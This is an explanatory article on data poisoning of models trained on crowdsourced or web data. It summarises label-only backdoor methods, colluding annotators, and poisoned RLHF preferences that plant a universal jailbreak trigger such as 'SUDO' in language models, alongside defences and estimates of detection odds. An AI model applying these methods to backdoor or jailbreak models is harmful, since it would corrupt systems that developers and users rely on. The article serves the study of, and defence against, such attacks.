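# Why deep learning models are hard to secure when their training data come from untrusted sources

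## What data poisoning is and how the argument runs

Data poisoning is the deliberate changing or adding of training data to change what a trained machine learning model does. It is possible whenever developers train a model on data they did not produce themselves, as they usually do in deep learning, the training of large neural networks. They pay crowd workers and outside firms to label images, download datasets that strangers compiled, and copy text from the web. These are all untrusted sources, meaning people, firms, websites, datasets or models that supply training data and whose honesty the developer cannot verify, though most are probably honest. A common argument concludes from this dependence on untrusted sources that nobody can make such models secure. Judging that argument requires some understanding of how a single example influences a model.

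### How an example gets its influence

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, its weights. The developer starts with a training set of pairs, each an input $x_i$ (say, a photograph) and the answer $y_i$ that somebody has given for it, and with a loss function $\ell$ that scores how far the model's answer lies from the given one. Training is a search for the weights $\theta$ that make the total loss small:

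$$\min_\theta \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) formulated learning in essentially this way. The formula already shows the security problem, since every example is one term in the sum and nothing records who wrote it. In practice, the training program computes, for each example, the change in the weights that would lower the loss. It then averages these changes, moves the weights a little and repeats. In *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models*, El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2022) therefore describe training as repeated averaging of vectors that come from different users.

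One dishonest contributor can move a mean to any value. Suppose ten people honestly measure a rod and report 9.5, 9.6, 9.7, 9.8, 9.9, 10.1, 10.2, 10.3, 10.4 and 10.5 centimetres. The mean is 10.0. If an eleventh person dishonestly reports 1,000, the mean rises to 100. If that person wants the mean to be exactly 50, they can report 450. The median, or middle value, of the first ten reports is also 10.0, but it stays between 9.9 and 10.1 whatever the eleventh person reports.

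The mean and the median each minimise a loss. The mean minimises the sum of squared distances to the data and the median minimises the sum of plain distances, so the choice of loss determines how far one contributor can move the result. An attacker can also move the median without limit, but only by planting at least as many values as there are honest ones. The example does not prove that one image can affect a neural network as much as one number can affect a mean, because pixel values have a maximum.

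An obvious defence is to discard values that look wrong. Barreno and colleagues analysed a simple detector that accepts any point within a fixed radius of the mean of its training data, and retrains only on points it has accepted. Such a detector rejects the report of 1,000. But an attacker can place points just inside the edge, wait for retraining to move the mean towards them, and then place more at the new edge. If the detector starts with $N$ honest points and every later point comes from the attacker, moving the mean by $D$ radii takes at least $N(e^D - 1)$ points, which is about $1.7N$ for one radius, $6.4N$ for two and $19N$ for three. The filter therefore helps, because an attack that needed one data point now needs a number that grows exponentially with the distance, but an attacker with enough points can still succeed.

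### Describing an attack

A poisoned example is a training item whose content or label an attacker has chosen. The poisoning rate is the share of the training data that is poisoned. A hundred poisoned examples make up 1% of a dataset of ten thousand items but 0.001% of a dataset of ten million.

Attackers want different things, and Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, sort their goals into three groups.

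- An indiscriminate attack makes the model worse in general. In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, showed how to make a spam filter useless by controlling 1% of its training messages.
- A targeted attack changes the model's answer on one or a few chosen inputs. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, cite an attack that makes a speech recogniser mishear one particular person saying one particular digit.
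- A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain feature, the trigger. A face recognition system might work normally until somebody puts on a certain pair of sunglasses.

Indiscriminate attacks usually cause a visible drop in accuracy, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a reference work from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. A targeted attack or a backdoor can leave accuracy almost unchanged, so a developer who tests only on clean data can miss it.

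The attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the model does what the attacker wanted. It means little unless the researchers say how they counted. For example, a backdoor might be meant to make a ten-class image classifier answer "dog" whenever a yellow square appears. If the testers put yellow squares on all their images, including those of dogs, a model without the backdoor scores about 10% by labelling the dogs correctly.

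A threat model specifies what the attacker wants, knows and can change, and results hold only under the threat model they assume. A defence that withstands an attacker who can flip 1% of the labels may do nothing against one who can edit the images. Researchers often assume the attacker knows more than is plausible, to study the worst case. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov assumed that the attacker knows the victim's entire training set. They called this assumption generally unrealistic, but noted that a real attacker could collect similar data instead.

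### What poisoning is not

Random error also puts wrong labels into training sets, but nobody chooses where those errors fall. In the example of the rod, the honest reports are off by up to half a centimetre in either direction, and the errors cancel out. A planted value pushes the result one way, and the attacker can choose the items where it does the most damage. Honest mistakes can also pile up in one direction, for instance when many annotators share a misconception. The difference is that an attacker plants errors deliberately and chooses where they go, which isn't always visible in the data.

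In an evasion attack, the attacker leaves training alone and gives the finished model a hostile input, such as a photograph altered slightly so that a soundly trained classifier gets it wrong. A backdoor attack also uses an altered input, but the alteration is a trigger that works only because someone planted an association with it during training. Vassilev and colleagues describe backdoors as the only attacks in the literature that need control over both training and test data.

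An attacker with access to a model's weights can change them directly, without tampering with the training data. A supplier who delivers a finished model can do this, and so can a company that a developer hires to carry out the whole training run. Such an attacker has far more power than one who can only contribute training examples.

### Early history and real cases

Research on data poisoning predates deep learning. Kearns and Li, whose theoretical work is the earliest that Barreno and colleagues know of, proved that a learner can in general keep its error below $\varepsilon$ only if an attacker controls less than $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$ of the training points, or about 9% for a target error of 10%. In 2006 Barreno and colleagues distinguished attacks that influence training from attacks that probe a finished learner, and targeted attacks from indiscriminate ones. These terms are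 still largely in use. In 2012 Biggio and colleagues treated poisoning as an optimisation problem, searching step by step for the training point that would most raise the error of a support vector machine, a standard classifier at the time. They tested the method on handwritten digits, and thought the threat practical because an attacker who cannot get into an existing database can often send it new data. In 2017 Gu and colleagues introduced backdoors with BadNets. They added a small patch to some training images and changed those images' labels, so that the network learned to put any image with the patch into the class they had chosen.

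Few poisoning attacks are known outside the laboratory. Vassilev and colleagues list Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which users corrupted within a day in 2016, mass mailings meant to retrain Gmail's spam filter, and doctored ransomware samples that someone submitted to the malware-scanning service VirusTotal. All three systems kept learning from what the public sent them. Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning hard to carry out in the real world because the attacker needs some control over training. The small number of known cases is weak evidence of safety, though, because a successful backdoor goes unnoticed.

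### The argument in six premises

1. *Outsiders must supply the data.* Deep learning models do best with more data than any trusted group can write, label or check. El-Mhamdi and colleagues set the roughly 4 billion words of the English Wikipedia against the $10^{15}$ words that a billion people produce in a decade if each writes a page a day. For images, labelling is the bottleneck, and AI Singapore's *Clean-image Backdoor* describes handing it to outside firms as normal practice.

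2. *Outsiders can alter labels or content.* An annotator can mount a label-only attack, which changes labels and leaves the images or texts untouched. Someone who merely publishes pictures can attempt a clean-label attack, in which every label looks correct to a human reader and only the content has been altered or chosen. This person need not contact the developer at all. As Goldblum and colleagues observe, it can suffice to leave the data on the web and wait for a collecting program to pick them up.

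3. *A few altered examples are enough.* If poisoning took a large share of the dataset, access to a small corner of it would be harmless. The project page of *Poison Frogs! Targeted Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* reports that a single innocent-looking image is sometimes sufficient, and "sometimes" is an important word there. For large general-purpose models, *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) reports that the effects of even tiny poisoning rates can survive the later training meant to make a model safe.

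4. *Nobody can reliably pick the poisoned examples out.* Data filtering, the removal of suspicious examples before training, works only if poisoned examples differ from honest ones in some way the developer can measure. Vassilev and colleagues cite a result that without assumptions about the attack, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a feature that occurs naturally in the data.

5. *Nobody can compute the best defence.* A developer who cannot remove the poison might still train in a way that blunts it. The optimal defence is the training procedure that does best against the worst poisoning the threat model allows. Finding that worst poisoning is already a nested problem, because the value of each candidate set of poisoned examples depends on the model that would result from training on it. Goldblum and colleagues call the attacker's version of this problem computationally expensive even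 with good shortcuts. The defender faces it again for every training procedure under consideration.

6. *A motivated attacker adapts.* Most defences have proved themselves against attacks that existed when their designers tested them. In federated learning, where many devices jointly train one model, attackers have got past filters by adding the filter's own criterion as a constraint when they optimise the attack, according to Vassilev and colleagues.

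Together, the claims about access and small numbers imply that an undefended model is vulnerable. The remaining steps concern defences, and they vary in strength. Although the best defence is hard to compute, a developer may still find one that is good enough for the threat at hand, perhaps even a certified defence, which comes with a proof that a stated amount of poisoning cannot change a given prediction. The argument therefore needs the premises about filtering and adaptation as well as the one about computation, and even then the conclusion depends on how strictly "secure" is defined.

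### A strong conclusion and a weak one

El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue that large models trained on data from untrusted sources cannot have both high accuracy and strong security. The stronger claim that no secure training is possible on such data is false if taken literally, because a program that ignores its training data is immune to poisoning. Such a program is useless, however, so the argument is about useful models.

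The argument rests on a limit to how accurately anyone can estimate a mean when some contributors lie. Suppose eleven contributors each report a value between $-\Delta$ and $+\Delta$, and one of them is dishonest. Ten report $-\Delta$ and one reports $+\Delta$. If the one who reported $+\Delta$ is the liar, the honest mean is $-\Delta$. But that person may be honest and have unusual data, in which case the liar is among the other ten and the honest mean is $-0.8\Delta$. The reports are identical in both cases, so any method must be wrong by at least $0.1\Delta$ in one of them. In general, $f$ liars among $N$ contributors force an error of at least $f\Delta/(N-f)$ in some case, and more computing power does not help.

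El-Mhamdi and colleagues put the unavoidable squared error at about $10^6$ for a model with $10^{12}$ parameters and one malicious user in a thousand. The figure is so large partly because it is a sum over all the parameters; spread evenly, it comes to a millionth for each. But an attacker need not spread it evenly, and the theorem does not establish what a model with such an error would actually do. El-Mhamdi and colleagues also acknowledge that training can withstand poisoning when honest contributors are in the majority and each supplies plenty of data from the same distribution. They think this is unrealistic for language, where honest people finish the same sentence in different ways, but accept that different people usually label a given image alike. Their version of the strong conclusion therefore applies much better to text than to labelled photographs.

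The weak form is that no general assurance of security is available today. Vassilev and colleagues come close to stating it when they write that widely used machine learning algorithms lack the kind of security proofs that cryptographers can give for some of their methods, and that developers adopt most defences because they appear to work. They add that fully robust systems "may be mathematically impossible without additional assumptions". This leans towards the strong form, but it leaves the impossibility uncertain and allows that further assumptions might make such systems possible.

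Each successful attack on a published defence supports the weak conclusion but adds little support for the strong one, because a better defence might exist. A proof that some training procedure withstands a stated amount of poisoning while the model stays useful refutes the strong conclusion under the proof's conditions. The weak conclusion holds until such proofs cover the attacks, data and model sizes that developers face.

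## Crowd labels: telling mistakes from sabotage

Developers often hire a crowd to label large datasets. ImageNet, the photograph collection behind much of the progress in computer vision, contains roughly 14 million annotations by some 25,000 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk platform, an average of about 560 each, according to Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues (2024) in *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels*. Almost anyone can join such a platform, and some workers are careless, so developers usually collect several labels for each item and combine them. This works well against honest mistakes, but it works against sabotage only if the saboteurs cannot put several of their own labels on the same item.

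### From several answers to one label

The simplest way to combine labels is a majority vote, which counts all workers equally. In 1979 Dawid and Skene published a method that also estimates how reliable each worker is, and many later methods build on it. It describes worker $m$ by a confusion matrix $A_m$, in which the entry $A_m(j,k)$ is the probability that the worker answers $j$ when the true label is $k$. The developer knows neither the true labels nor these probabilities, and so starts from a guess at the labels, such as the majority vote, and alternates between estimating the probabilities from the current labels and updating the labels using those probabilities.

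1. *Estimate the labels.* For each item $n$, calculate the probability $q_n(k)$ that its true label is $k$, given the workers' answers $y_n^{(m)}$ and the current matrices. Here $d(k)$ is the current estimate of how common label $k$ is:
$$q_n(k) \;\propto\; d(k)\prod_{m} A_m\big(y_n^{(m)},\,k\big)$$

2. *Estimate the workers.* Recalculate each matrix from the items that the worker labelled, counting each item towards every possible label in proportion to its probability, and update $d(k)$ in the same way:
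$$A_m(j,k) = \frac{\sum_{n:\,y_n^{(m)}=j} q_n(k)}{\sum_{n} q_n(k)}$$

The developer repeats the steps until the numbers settle, which they may do on a solution that is not the best one.

The method amounts to a weighted vote when the two labels are equally common and workers err equally often in both directions. A worker who is right with probability $p$ gets the weight $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. That is 2.20 for someone who is right 90% of the time and 0.41 for someone who is right 60% of the time, so one good worker outweighs five mediocre ones. A worker who guesses at random has a weight of zero, and one who is usually wrong has a negative weight, so their vote counts as evidence for the other label. Crude sabotage therefore fails, but an attacker who builds up a good record gains a lot of influence.

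Majority voting and the Dawid–Skene method both assume that workers err independently, meaning that, given an item's true label, one worker's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. This assumption can fail even when all workers are honest, because a confusing picture can lead many of them to make the same mistake. Colluding workers violate it deliberately by coordinating their wrong labels.

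### What collusion does to a vote

Suppose five workers label each picture as a cat or a dog, and each of them errs independently 10% of the time. The majority is wrong when at least three err:

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,0.1^{k}\,0.9^{5-k} \approx 0.9\%$$

Suppose 20% of the workers agree to give the wrong answer on certain pictures. A randomly chosen worker then mislabels one of those pictures with probability $0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.28$, and the majority is wrong on about 13.8% of them. The colluders answer honestly everywhere else, so the dataset as a whole looks much as it did before. Buying eleven labels per picture would reduce the majority's error rate on the targeted pictures to about 5.8%, at more than twice the cost.

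When five workers label each picture and the majority decides, three colluding accounts that label the same picture always win the vote. If the platform assigns work at random, three particular accounts will almost never all get the same picture. With 1,000 workers, the chance is about one in 17 million for any given picture. If workers can pick their own tasks, the three accounts can decide the labels of as many pictures as they have time for.

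The Dawid–Skene method offers little protection against workers who collude to mislabel a few pictures, because their honest answers on other pictures earn them high weights. Ibrahim and colleagues call collusion particularly harmful to methods that assume workers answer independently. They describe a few newer methods that look for colluders as outliers in the pattern of agreement between workers. These methods only work if colluders agree with each other noticeably more than honest workers do, which may not happen when a group lies on one item in a hundred.

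### Attackers who choose what to label

In 2018 Miao and colleagues designed an attack that protects the malicious workers' reputation. These workers agree with the honest ones on items whose labels they cannot change, and vote wrongly on items whose labels they can. The attack assumes that the attacker knows which aggregation method the platform uses and cannot choose which items the malicious workers label. *Black-Box Data Poisoning Attacks on Crowdsourcing* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2023) drops both assumptions. Its attacker chooses the items as well as the answers, and plans the attack against a substitute method such as Dawid–Skene, hoping it will also work against the platform's unknown method. The attacker favours items on which honest workers disagree, because a few votes can change those labels and a wrong answer there does little damage to a worker's reputation.

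The experiments used four existing crowdsourced datasets, adding five malicious accounts that each labelled half the items. The attack success rate was the share of correct combined labels that became wrong, averaged over eight aggregation methods.

| Workers' task | Honest labels per item | Attackers' share of all labels | Correct labels overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put two events in order | 10 | 20% | 26% |
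| Judge whether one sentence follows from another | 10 | 20% | 41% |
| Judge the tone of a company review | 20 | 11% | 11% |
| Judge whether two product listings match | 3 | 45% | 55% |

The five attacking accounts were only 3–6% of the workforce, but the attack took more work than that share suggests. The attackers labelled between 2 and 29 times as many items as the average honest worker, and in the product task they cast almost half the votes. A platform that limits how much one account can label would force them to open many more accounts. They also knew the honest workers' answers in advance, which few real platforms would reveal. In a further test, they knew the honest answers for only 30% of the items but still overturned 5.7 times as many labels on average as the attack of Miao and colleagues.

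This attack is indiscriminate and works best on items whose correct label is unclear. An attacker who needs particular pictures mislabelled may find that the honest workers all agree on their labels.

### How ordinary errors hide deliberate ones

Honest crowd workers make many mistakes. In the four datasets that Chen and colleagues used, the average honest worker got between 16% and 21% of test questions wrong. If five workers each err independently 20% of the time, their majority vote is still wrong on 5.8% of items.

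Datasets that researchers treat as standards have similar problems. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025) reports that at least 18% of the pedestrian annotations in KITTI, a widely used collection of street scenes for self-driving research, were missing or inaccurate. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) found that missing boxes around objects were by far the most common error across several datasets and that wrong class names were rare, so the KITTI figure does not carry over to datasets with one label per picture. Most researchers still use ImageNet's 2012 labels. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) redid the labels of its validation set, the part used to measure accuracy. Measured accuracy rose by up to 1.2% for conventional image classifiers and by 5–6% for language models that accept images, so some of the models' apparent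 mistakes were errors in the labels.

A developer who finds a wrong label therefore learns very little about whether anyone meant harm. Correcting all the labels is expensive and unreliable. The method in *From Label Error Detection to Correction* left up to 66% of the known errors undetected, and poor annotators may introduce more errors than they remove.

Developers also have a good reason to tolerate some error. Diochnos explains in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) that random errors preserve the ranking of classifiers on average. If each label is flipped with the same probability $\eta$, below one half, a classifier whose true error rate is $R$ disagrees with a share $\eta + (1-2\eta)R$ of the labels. This share rises with $R$, so with enough data the classifier that best fits the noisy labels is still the most accurate. The argument fails when somebody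 chooses which labels to flip, so a developer who knows that a model copes with 5% random error still knows almost nothing about how 2% deliberate error would affect it.

### Backdoors planted through labels alone

*Label Poisoning is All You Need* (Jha, Hayase and Oh, 2023) showed that an attacker can plant a backdoor by changing only labels. Until recently, most researchers thought the attacker also had to tamper with the images, since the model has to see the trigger during training to learn it. The experiments used CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes. The attacker first trains a private model with an ordinary backdoor, using images that do contain the trigger. The attacker then searches for labels on the clean images that push a model's weights in nearly the same direction, step by step, as the poisoned images did. Finally, the attacker changes the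 labels for which the search most strongly favours a wrong class.

When the attacker changed 1,000 labels, or 2% of the dataset, the model assigned 99.4% of the test pictures with the trigger to the class the attacker wanted. Accuracy on clean pictures fell by only 1.8%. The trigger in this test was a faint wave pattern over the whole picture. The researchers found no strong attack with a trigger of only three pixels. Their main results assume that the attacker knows the training pictures and the victim's type of model, though they report that the attack still works, but less well, when the attacker knows less.

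Jha and colleagues present crowdsourcing as one of the main settings for the attack and argue that colluding workers could go unnoticed because crowd labels are so noisy. But the attacker in their experiment sets the final label of every chosen picture, which is difficult when workers vote on the labels. In the example with five votes and 20% colluders, only about 138 of 1,000 intended changes would succeed if the platform assigned the work at random.

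A firm that does all the labelling faces no such obstacle. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024), by researchers at Zhejiang University and Ant Group, considers a developer who collects pictures and sends them to an outside provider for labelling. Earlier work had planted backdoors in this setting only in data where each picture can have several labels, using sets of labels as triggers. The new attack uses a feature that some pictures already have by chance. The attacker scores the pixels in one corner of each picture with a simple formula, then gives the highest-scoring 5% of pictures the same false label. The model learns to predict that label from the corner pattern.

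On CIFAR-10, a common type of image network gave the attacker's label to 89.9% of the test pictures that already had the feature, and to 48.2% of those the attacker had edited slightly to add it. Both figures exclude pictures for which the attacker's label was correct, and both started at about 10%. For a different type of network, the figures were 62.7% and 39.1%. This attack is much weaker than that of Jha and colleagues, but the attacker needs no knowledge of the model. The researchers expect that complex data augmentation, which makes random changes to the pictures during training, might disrupt the attack. They did not test the attack against existing defences.

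More recent work suggests that a developer can find many of these labels by checking them against the pictures. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, reproduced the attack of Jha and colleagues with 1,500 changed labels. They then ran the pictures through a public image network that had not been trained on the dataset's labels, and deleted those that looked much more like another class than like their own. When the attacker wanted trucks to pass as deer, deleting about 6% of the data and retraining cut the attack success rate from 99.7% to 0.2%. When the attacker wanted dogs to pass as cats, cats as dogs, or cars as trucks, the rate fell from at least 94% to about 24%.

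The difference probably comes from how plausible the false labels are. Dey and Islam counted 265 dog pictures that could be labeled "cat" without most of the similar pictures contradicting the label, but no truck pictures that could be labeled "deer" in this way. An attacker can hide among honest mistakes only where people or machines might make such mistakes. However, Dey and Islam trained models for only one pair with a count of zero, trucks and deer, so the pattern rests on a single case.

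They also tried an attacker who knew about the check and chose which labels to change to evade it. On the dog and cat pictures, the check then caught only 1.4% of the changed labels. But staying hidden weakened the attack. Its success rate was about 24% after the developer deleted the most suspicious 5% of the data. Without any deletion it was only four or five points higher, compared with about 95% for an attacker who did not hide. A more thorough attacker might do better, since this one did not redo the search for labels with the check in mind. The public network was already good at recognising the kinds of objects in CIFAR-10, and nobody knows yet how well the check would work on medical scans or satellite pictures.

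### Preference labels for language models

Developers of language models also use human labels to teach a model how to behave. Annotators see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), these choices train a reward model, which scores answers, and the language model then learns to write answers that score highly. A common formula for the choices gives each answer $a$ a score $s_a$ and sets

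$$\Pr(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \frac{e^{s_a}}{e^{s_a}+e^{s_b}}$$

If $a$ scores one point higher than $b$, honest annotators still prefer $b$ about 27% of the time. Disagreement is normal, so a single flipped preference looks like a difference in taste. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) attributes noise in preference data to difficult comparisons, scarce experts and systematic differences between annotators.

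In 2024 Rando and Tramèr used poisoned preferences to plant a universal jailbreak, a trigger word such as "SUDO" that makes the finished model comply with harmful requests. *GREAT* (2025), which extends such attacks to triggers based on emotion, lists theirs among several attacks that need as little as 1–5% poisoned data. *SAFER* (2025) cites work that planted a backdoor with 0.5% poisoned preferences, and other work that manipulated models by flipping 0.3% of the preference labels. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes RankPoison, an attack in which a malicious annotator flips preferences so that the model writes unusually long answers whenever a prompt begins with a certain word.

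These percentages are not directly comparable, because the attackers have different goals and abilities. An annotator who only compares answers must use a trigger word that already appears in the prompts, whereas someone who also writes the prompts can insert one.

*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (October 2026) points the other way. It tested two models, with 2.8 and 7 billion parameters, on preference data of which 10% was poisoned to make them speak badly of AI when the subject came up. The models learned to prefer the attacker's answers in the poisoned pairs, but this carried over only partly to their replies to new prompts. The training method, direct preference optimisation, may explain this. It skips the reward model and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, so the preferred answer can still be unlikely. The result suggests that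 the effect of poisoned preferences varies a great deal with the attacker's goal and the training method, and that a low poisoning rate that works in one experiment may not work in another.

### What checks on workers can stop

Developers usually check workers by mixing in test items with known answers. Suppose each worker gets ten two-choice test items and must get at least eight right. Someone who guesses at random passes only 5.5% of the time, while a worker who is right 90% of the time passes 93% of the time. Test items therefore stop most workers who guess, and nearly all who lie indiscriminately.

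Test questions do little against a worker who lies selectively. Someone who falsifies 3% of their answers has a 74% chance of answering all ten test questions honestly, and one extra error among ten looks like an ordinary slip. Chen and colleagues measured this with two malicious accounts that labelled no more than the average worker. On the tasks about company reviews and product listings, the malicious accounts scored better on test items than the honest workers did (87% against 80%, and 91% against 79%). On the other two tasks they scored about nine points worse, but their scores of around 75% would still have passed many real tests.

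Identity checks make it harder for one person on an anonymous platform to open the three accounts needed to win a vote among five labellers. Combined with random assignment and a limit on how much each account can label, they stop a lone attacker and most small groups. They do not stop an attacker who bribes or recruits many real people, or a labelling firm that employs all the voters.

A developer can also record who supplied which data and use this in training. *Contributor-Aware Defenses Against Adversarial Backdoor Attacks* (Dawson, Umer and Polikar, 2022) trains a separate model for each contributor. Each model learns from that contributor's labels and uses everyone else's pictures without their labels, and the models then vote on new pictures. An attacker can plant a backdoor in the model trained on their labels, but the other models aren't trained on the false labels that go with the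 trigger. The developer doesn't need to know which contributor is dishonest or what the trigger looks like.

In the tests, five contributors supplied the data, and up to three of them were attackers. Each attacker's share was 10% of the dataset and was entirely poisoned. With one attacker, an ordinary model correctly classified only 12% of the CIFAR-10 test pictures with the trigger added, while the vote got 93% right. With three attackers, the vote still got between 92% and 93% right.

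The defence worked even though three of the five contributors were attackers, because each attacker had a different target class, so any one trigger could take over only one model. Three contributors who shared a trigger and a target would presumably win the vote three to two, just as three colluding accounts win a vote on a single label, but Dawson and colleagues did not test this. The defence stops attackers who work alone, even if there are several of them, but it cannot help a developer who buys all the labels from one firm. It is also hard to apply to a large crowd, because 560 labels from one worker are too few to train a model on well. The developer would have to pool the workers into groups, and a few colluding accounts could then end up in most of the groups.

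## Multi-label annotation: why wrong labels are harder to notice

When each picture has only one label, a checker who sees "deer" on a picture of a truck knows at once that the label is wrong. Many datasets are multi-label data, in which each item carries a set of labels, such as every kind of object in a photograph. With $K$ possible categories, the label of a picture is a list of $K$ yes-or-no answers:

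$$y = (l_1, l_2, \dots, l_K), \qquad l_i \in \{0,1\}$$

Here $l_i = 1$ means that the picture contains category $i$. MS-COCO, a widely used collection of pictures of everyday scenes, has 80 categories, so there are $2^{80}$ possible label sets, or about $1.2 \times 10^{24}$, compared with 80 if each picture had one label.

A full check of one picture therefore takes 80 judgements. Lin, Maire and colleagues (2014), in *Microsoft COCO*, started with 91 categories and considered it too expensive to ask workers about each one for every picture. They asked about 11 broad groups instead, and workers looked for cats and dogs only if they had seen an animal.

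Missing labels are particularly hard to notice. If a street scene contains a person, a car and a traffic light but is labelled only "person" and "car", both labels are correct, so a checker has to search the picture for what the list leaves out. Honest annotators also miss many objects. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* estimates that the original labels miss 13.1% of the visible objects in MS-COCO and 18.6% in PASCAL VOC, another standard collection. Many of these omissions don't change the label set, because a picture with one labelled person and one overlooked person still gets the label "person".

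*RePOPE* (2025) counted errors in the answers to questions about whether a certain object appears in one of 500 MS-COCO pictures. Of the answers implied by the original labels, 9.3% of the "yes" answers and 1.7% of the "no" answers were wrong. A typical picture lacks most of the 80 categories, so at these rates, one with three labelled categories would have about 0.3 false labels and 1.3 missing ones. The estimate for missing labels is probably too high, since many of the questions were about common objects or objects that often appear together.

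Labels are also correlated: a picture with a keyboard often has a mouse too. Models for multi-label data use these correlations to improve their predictions, so a model can learn a false rule about a combination of objects while still labeling each object correctly in other pictures.

### A backdoor made of ordinary objects

In 2020 Junyu Lin and colleagues built backdoor triggers from ordinary picture content, but their attacker had to alter the training pictures. *Clean-image Backdoor* (2023), by Kangjie Chen, Xiaoxuan Lou and colleagues, was the first to show that changing labels alone can plant a backdoor of this kind. The attacker is a labelling firm that cannot change the pictures and knows nothing about the model or how the developer will train it. The attack has three steps.

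1. *Choose a trigger.* The trigger is a combination of categories that already occurs in the data. It should be short, appear in a suitable share of the pictures and matter in practice. For MS-COCO the researchers chose a person, a car and a traffic light.
2. *Choose a target.* To make an object disappear, the attacker picks the category in the trigger that goes least with the others, here the traffic light. To make an object appear, the attacker picks the category that goes best with them, here a truck. Doing both renames the object.
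3. *Change the labels.* The attacker makes the same change to every picture whose labels include the whole trigger.

The trained model then fails to detect traffic lights in scenes that also contain people and cars. An ordinary street can trigger the backdoor without anyone adding a sticker.

Chen, Lou and colleagues tested the disappearing attack on MS-COCO and on the 2007 and 2012 editions of PASCAL VOC, which have 20 categories and roughly 10,000 pictures each. For VOC, the trigger was a person and a car appearing together, and the attack aimed to make the model miss the car. They trained ML-Decoder models, which use attention to locate the features of each category, and ML-GCN models, which use a graph of how labels occur together. They calculated the attack success rate as the share of test pictures containing the trigger in which the poisoned model missed the target, excluding pictures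 in which a clean model also missed it. They measured general performance by mean average precision, which scores how well a model ranks pictures that contain a category above those that don't, averaged over all categories.

| Dataset and poisoning rate | Model | Target missed by clean model | Attack success rate | Mean average precision, clean → poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC 2007, 5% | ML-Decoder | 9.4% | 88.1% | 95.2 → 93.7 |
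| VOC 2007, 5% | ML-GCN | 23.6% | 93.8% | 90.8 → 89.9 |
| VOC 2012, 5% | ML-Decoder | 10.4% | 85.5% | 95.0 → 93.5 |
| VOC 2012, 5% | ML-GCN | 27.8% | 85.0% | 90.1 → 89.2 |
| MS-COCO, 1.5% | ML-Decoder | 9.6% | 89.1% | 90.0 → 89.5 |
| MS-COCO, 1.5% | ML-GCN | 36.6% | 96.1% | 82.6 → 82.3 |

The highest success rate the researchers report, 98.2%, is the peak ML-GCN reached during training on MS-COCO. The table instead lists rates for the model versions with the best precision on clean data, which are the ones a developer would have kept.

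A poisoning rate of 1.5% on MS-COCO means about 1,200 altered pictures. In a separate test, the researchers altered only 280 pictures, about 0.35% of the training set, for each of five triggers, which ranged from two to six categories. Shorter triggers worked better because many correctly labelled pictures contain most of a long trigger's categories, and the model learns from them that the target is still there. The success rate also rose with the poisoning rate, and the researchers judged 1.5% enough for an effective attack.

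The method also works on text. Changing the topic labels on 5% of a collection of news stories made the model omit the target topic in 91.6% of cases.

Chen, Lou and colleagues then considered seven existing defences. Methods that reconstruct a trigger patch did not apply, since there was no patch. Overlaying other pictures on a suspicious one, mapping which pixels the model relied on, and clustering the model's internal responses all failed to reveal the backdoor. After part of the model was retrained on 5,000 clean pictures, the attack still succeeded 65% of the time, and removing rarely active neurons made it stronger. Transforming the input pictures cut the attack's success rate from 90% to 38%, but also lowered the model's mean average precision from 90 to 70. *Defending against Clean-Image Backdoor Attack in Multi-Label Classification* (Lee, Tsai and colleagues, 2024) later described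 a repair designed for this attack, which resets some of the model's weights and retrains it briefly, and reported that it works on two datasets.

All seven defences examine the model or its inputs, but none compares the training labels with the pictures, even though the attacker has left evidence in the mismatches between them.

### What a spot check would find

Suppose a developer rechecks a random 1% of 80,000 training pictures, which takes 64,000 yes-or-no judgements. If the attacker altered 280 pictures, the sample of 800 will contain about three of them. It will also contain many accidental omissions. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* found 2,685 unlabelled objects in 5,000 MS-COCO pictures, counting only those that were at least 40 pixels high and that annotators clearly agreed on. At that rate, the sample would have about 430 such omissions, which would make three missing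 traffic-light labels hard to notice.

The developer would do better to look for omissions that share a context. If the attacker altered 1,200 pictures, the sample will contain about 12 street scenes with people, cars and traffic lights, and the traffic light will be missing from the labels of every one. Even if honest annotators overlooked half of all traffic lights, they would miss all 12 only about one time in 4,000. If the attacker altered only 280 pictures, the sample will contain about three such scenes, and the same annotators would miss all three one time in eight. These odds assume that honest omissions are independent, which they may not be, since traffic lights are often small and busy streets are hard to label. Still, a spot check could probably expose the attack at the strength shown in the table, but not the version with 280 pictures.

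### Whether one firm labels everything

The attack assumes that one provider labels all the affected pictures and that nobody labels them again. For MS-COCO, by contrast, Lin and colleagues had eight workers label each picture and counted a category as present if any one of them marked it.

This rule makes it very difficult to hide an object. Suppose 20% of the workers collude to omit traffic lights from the chosen pictures, and the others honestly overlook them 30% of the time. A randomly chosen worker then omits the traffic light with probability $0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.3 = 0.44$, and all eight do so with probability

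$$0.44^8 \approx 0.14\%$$

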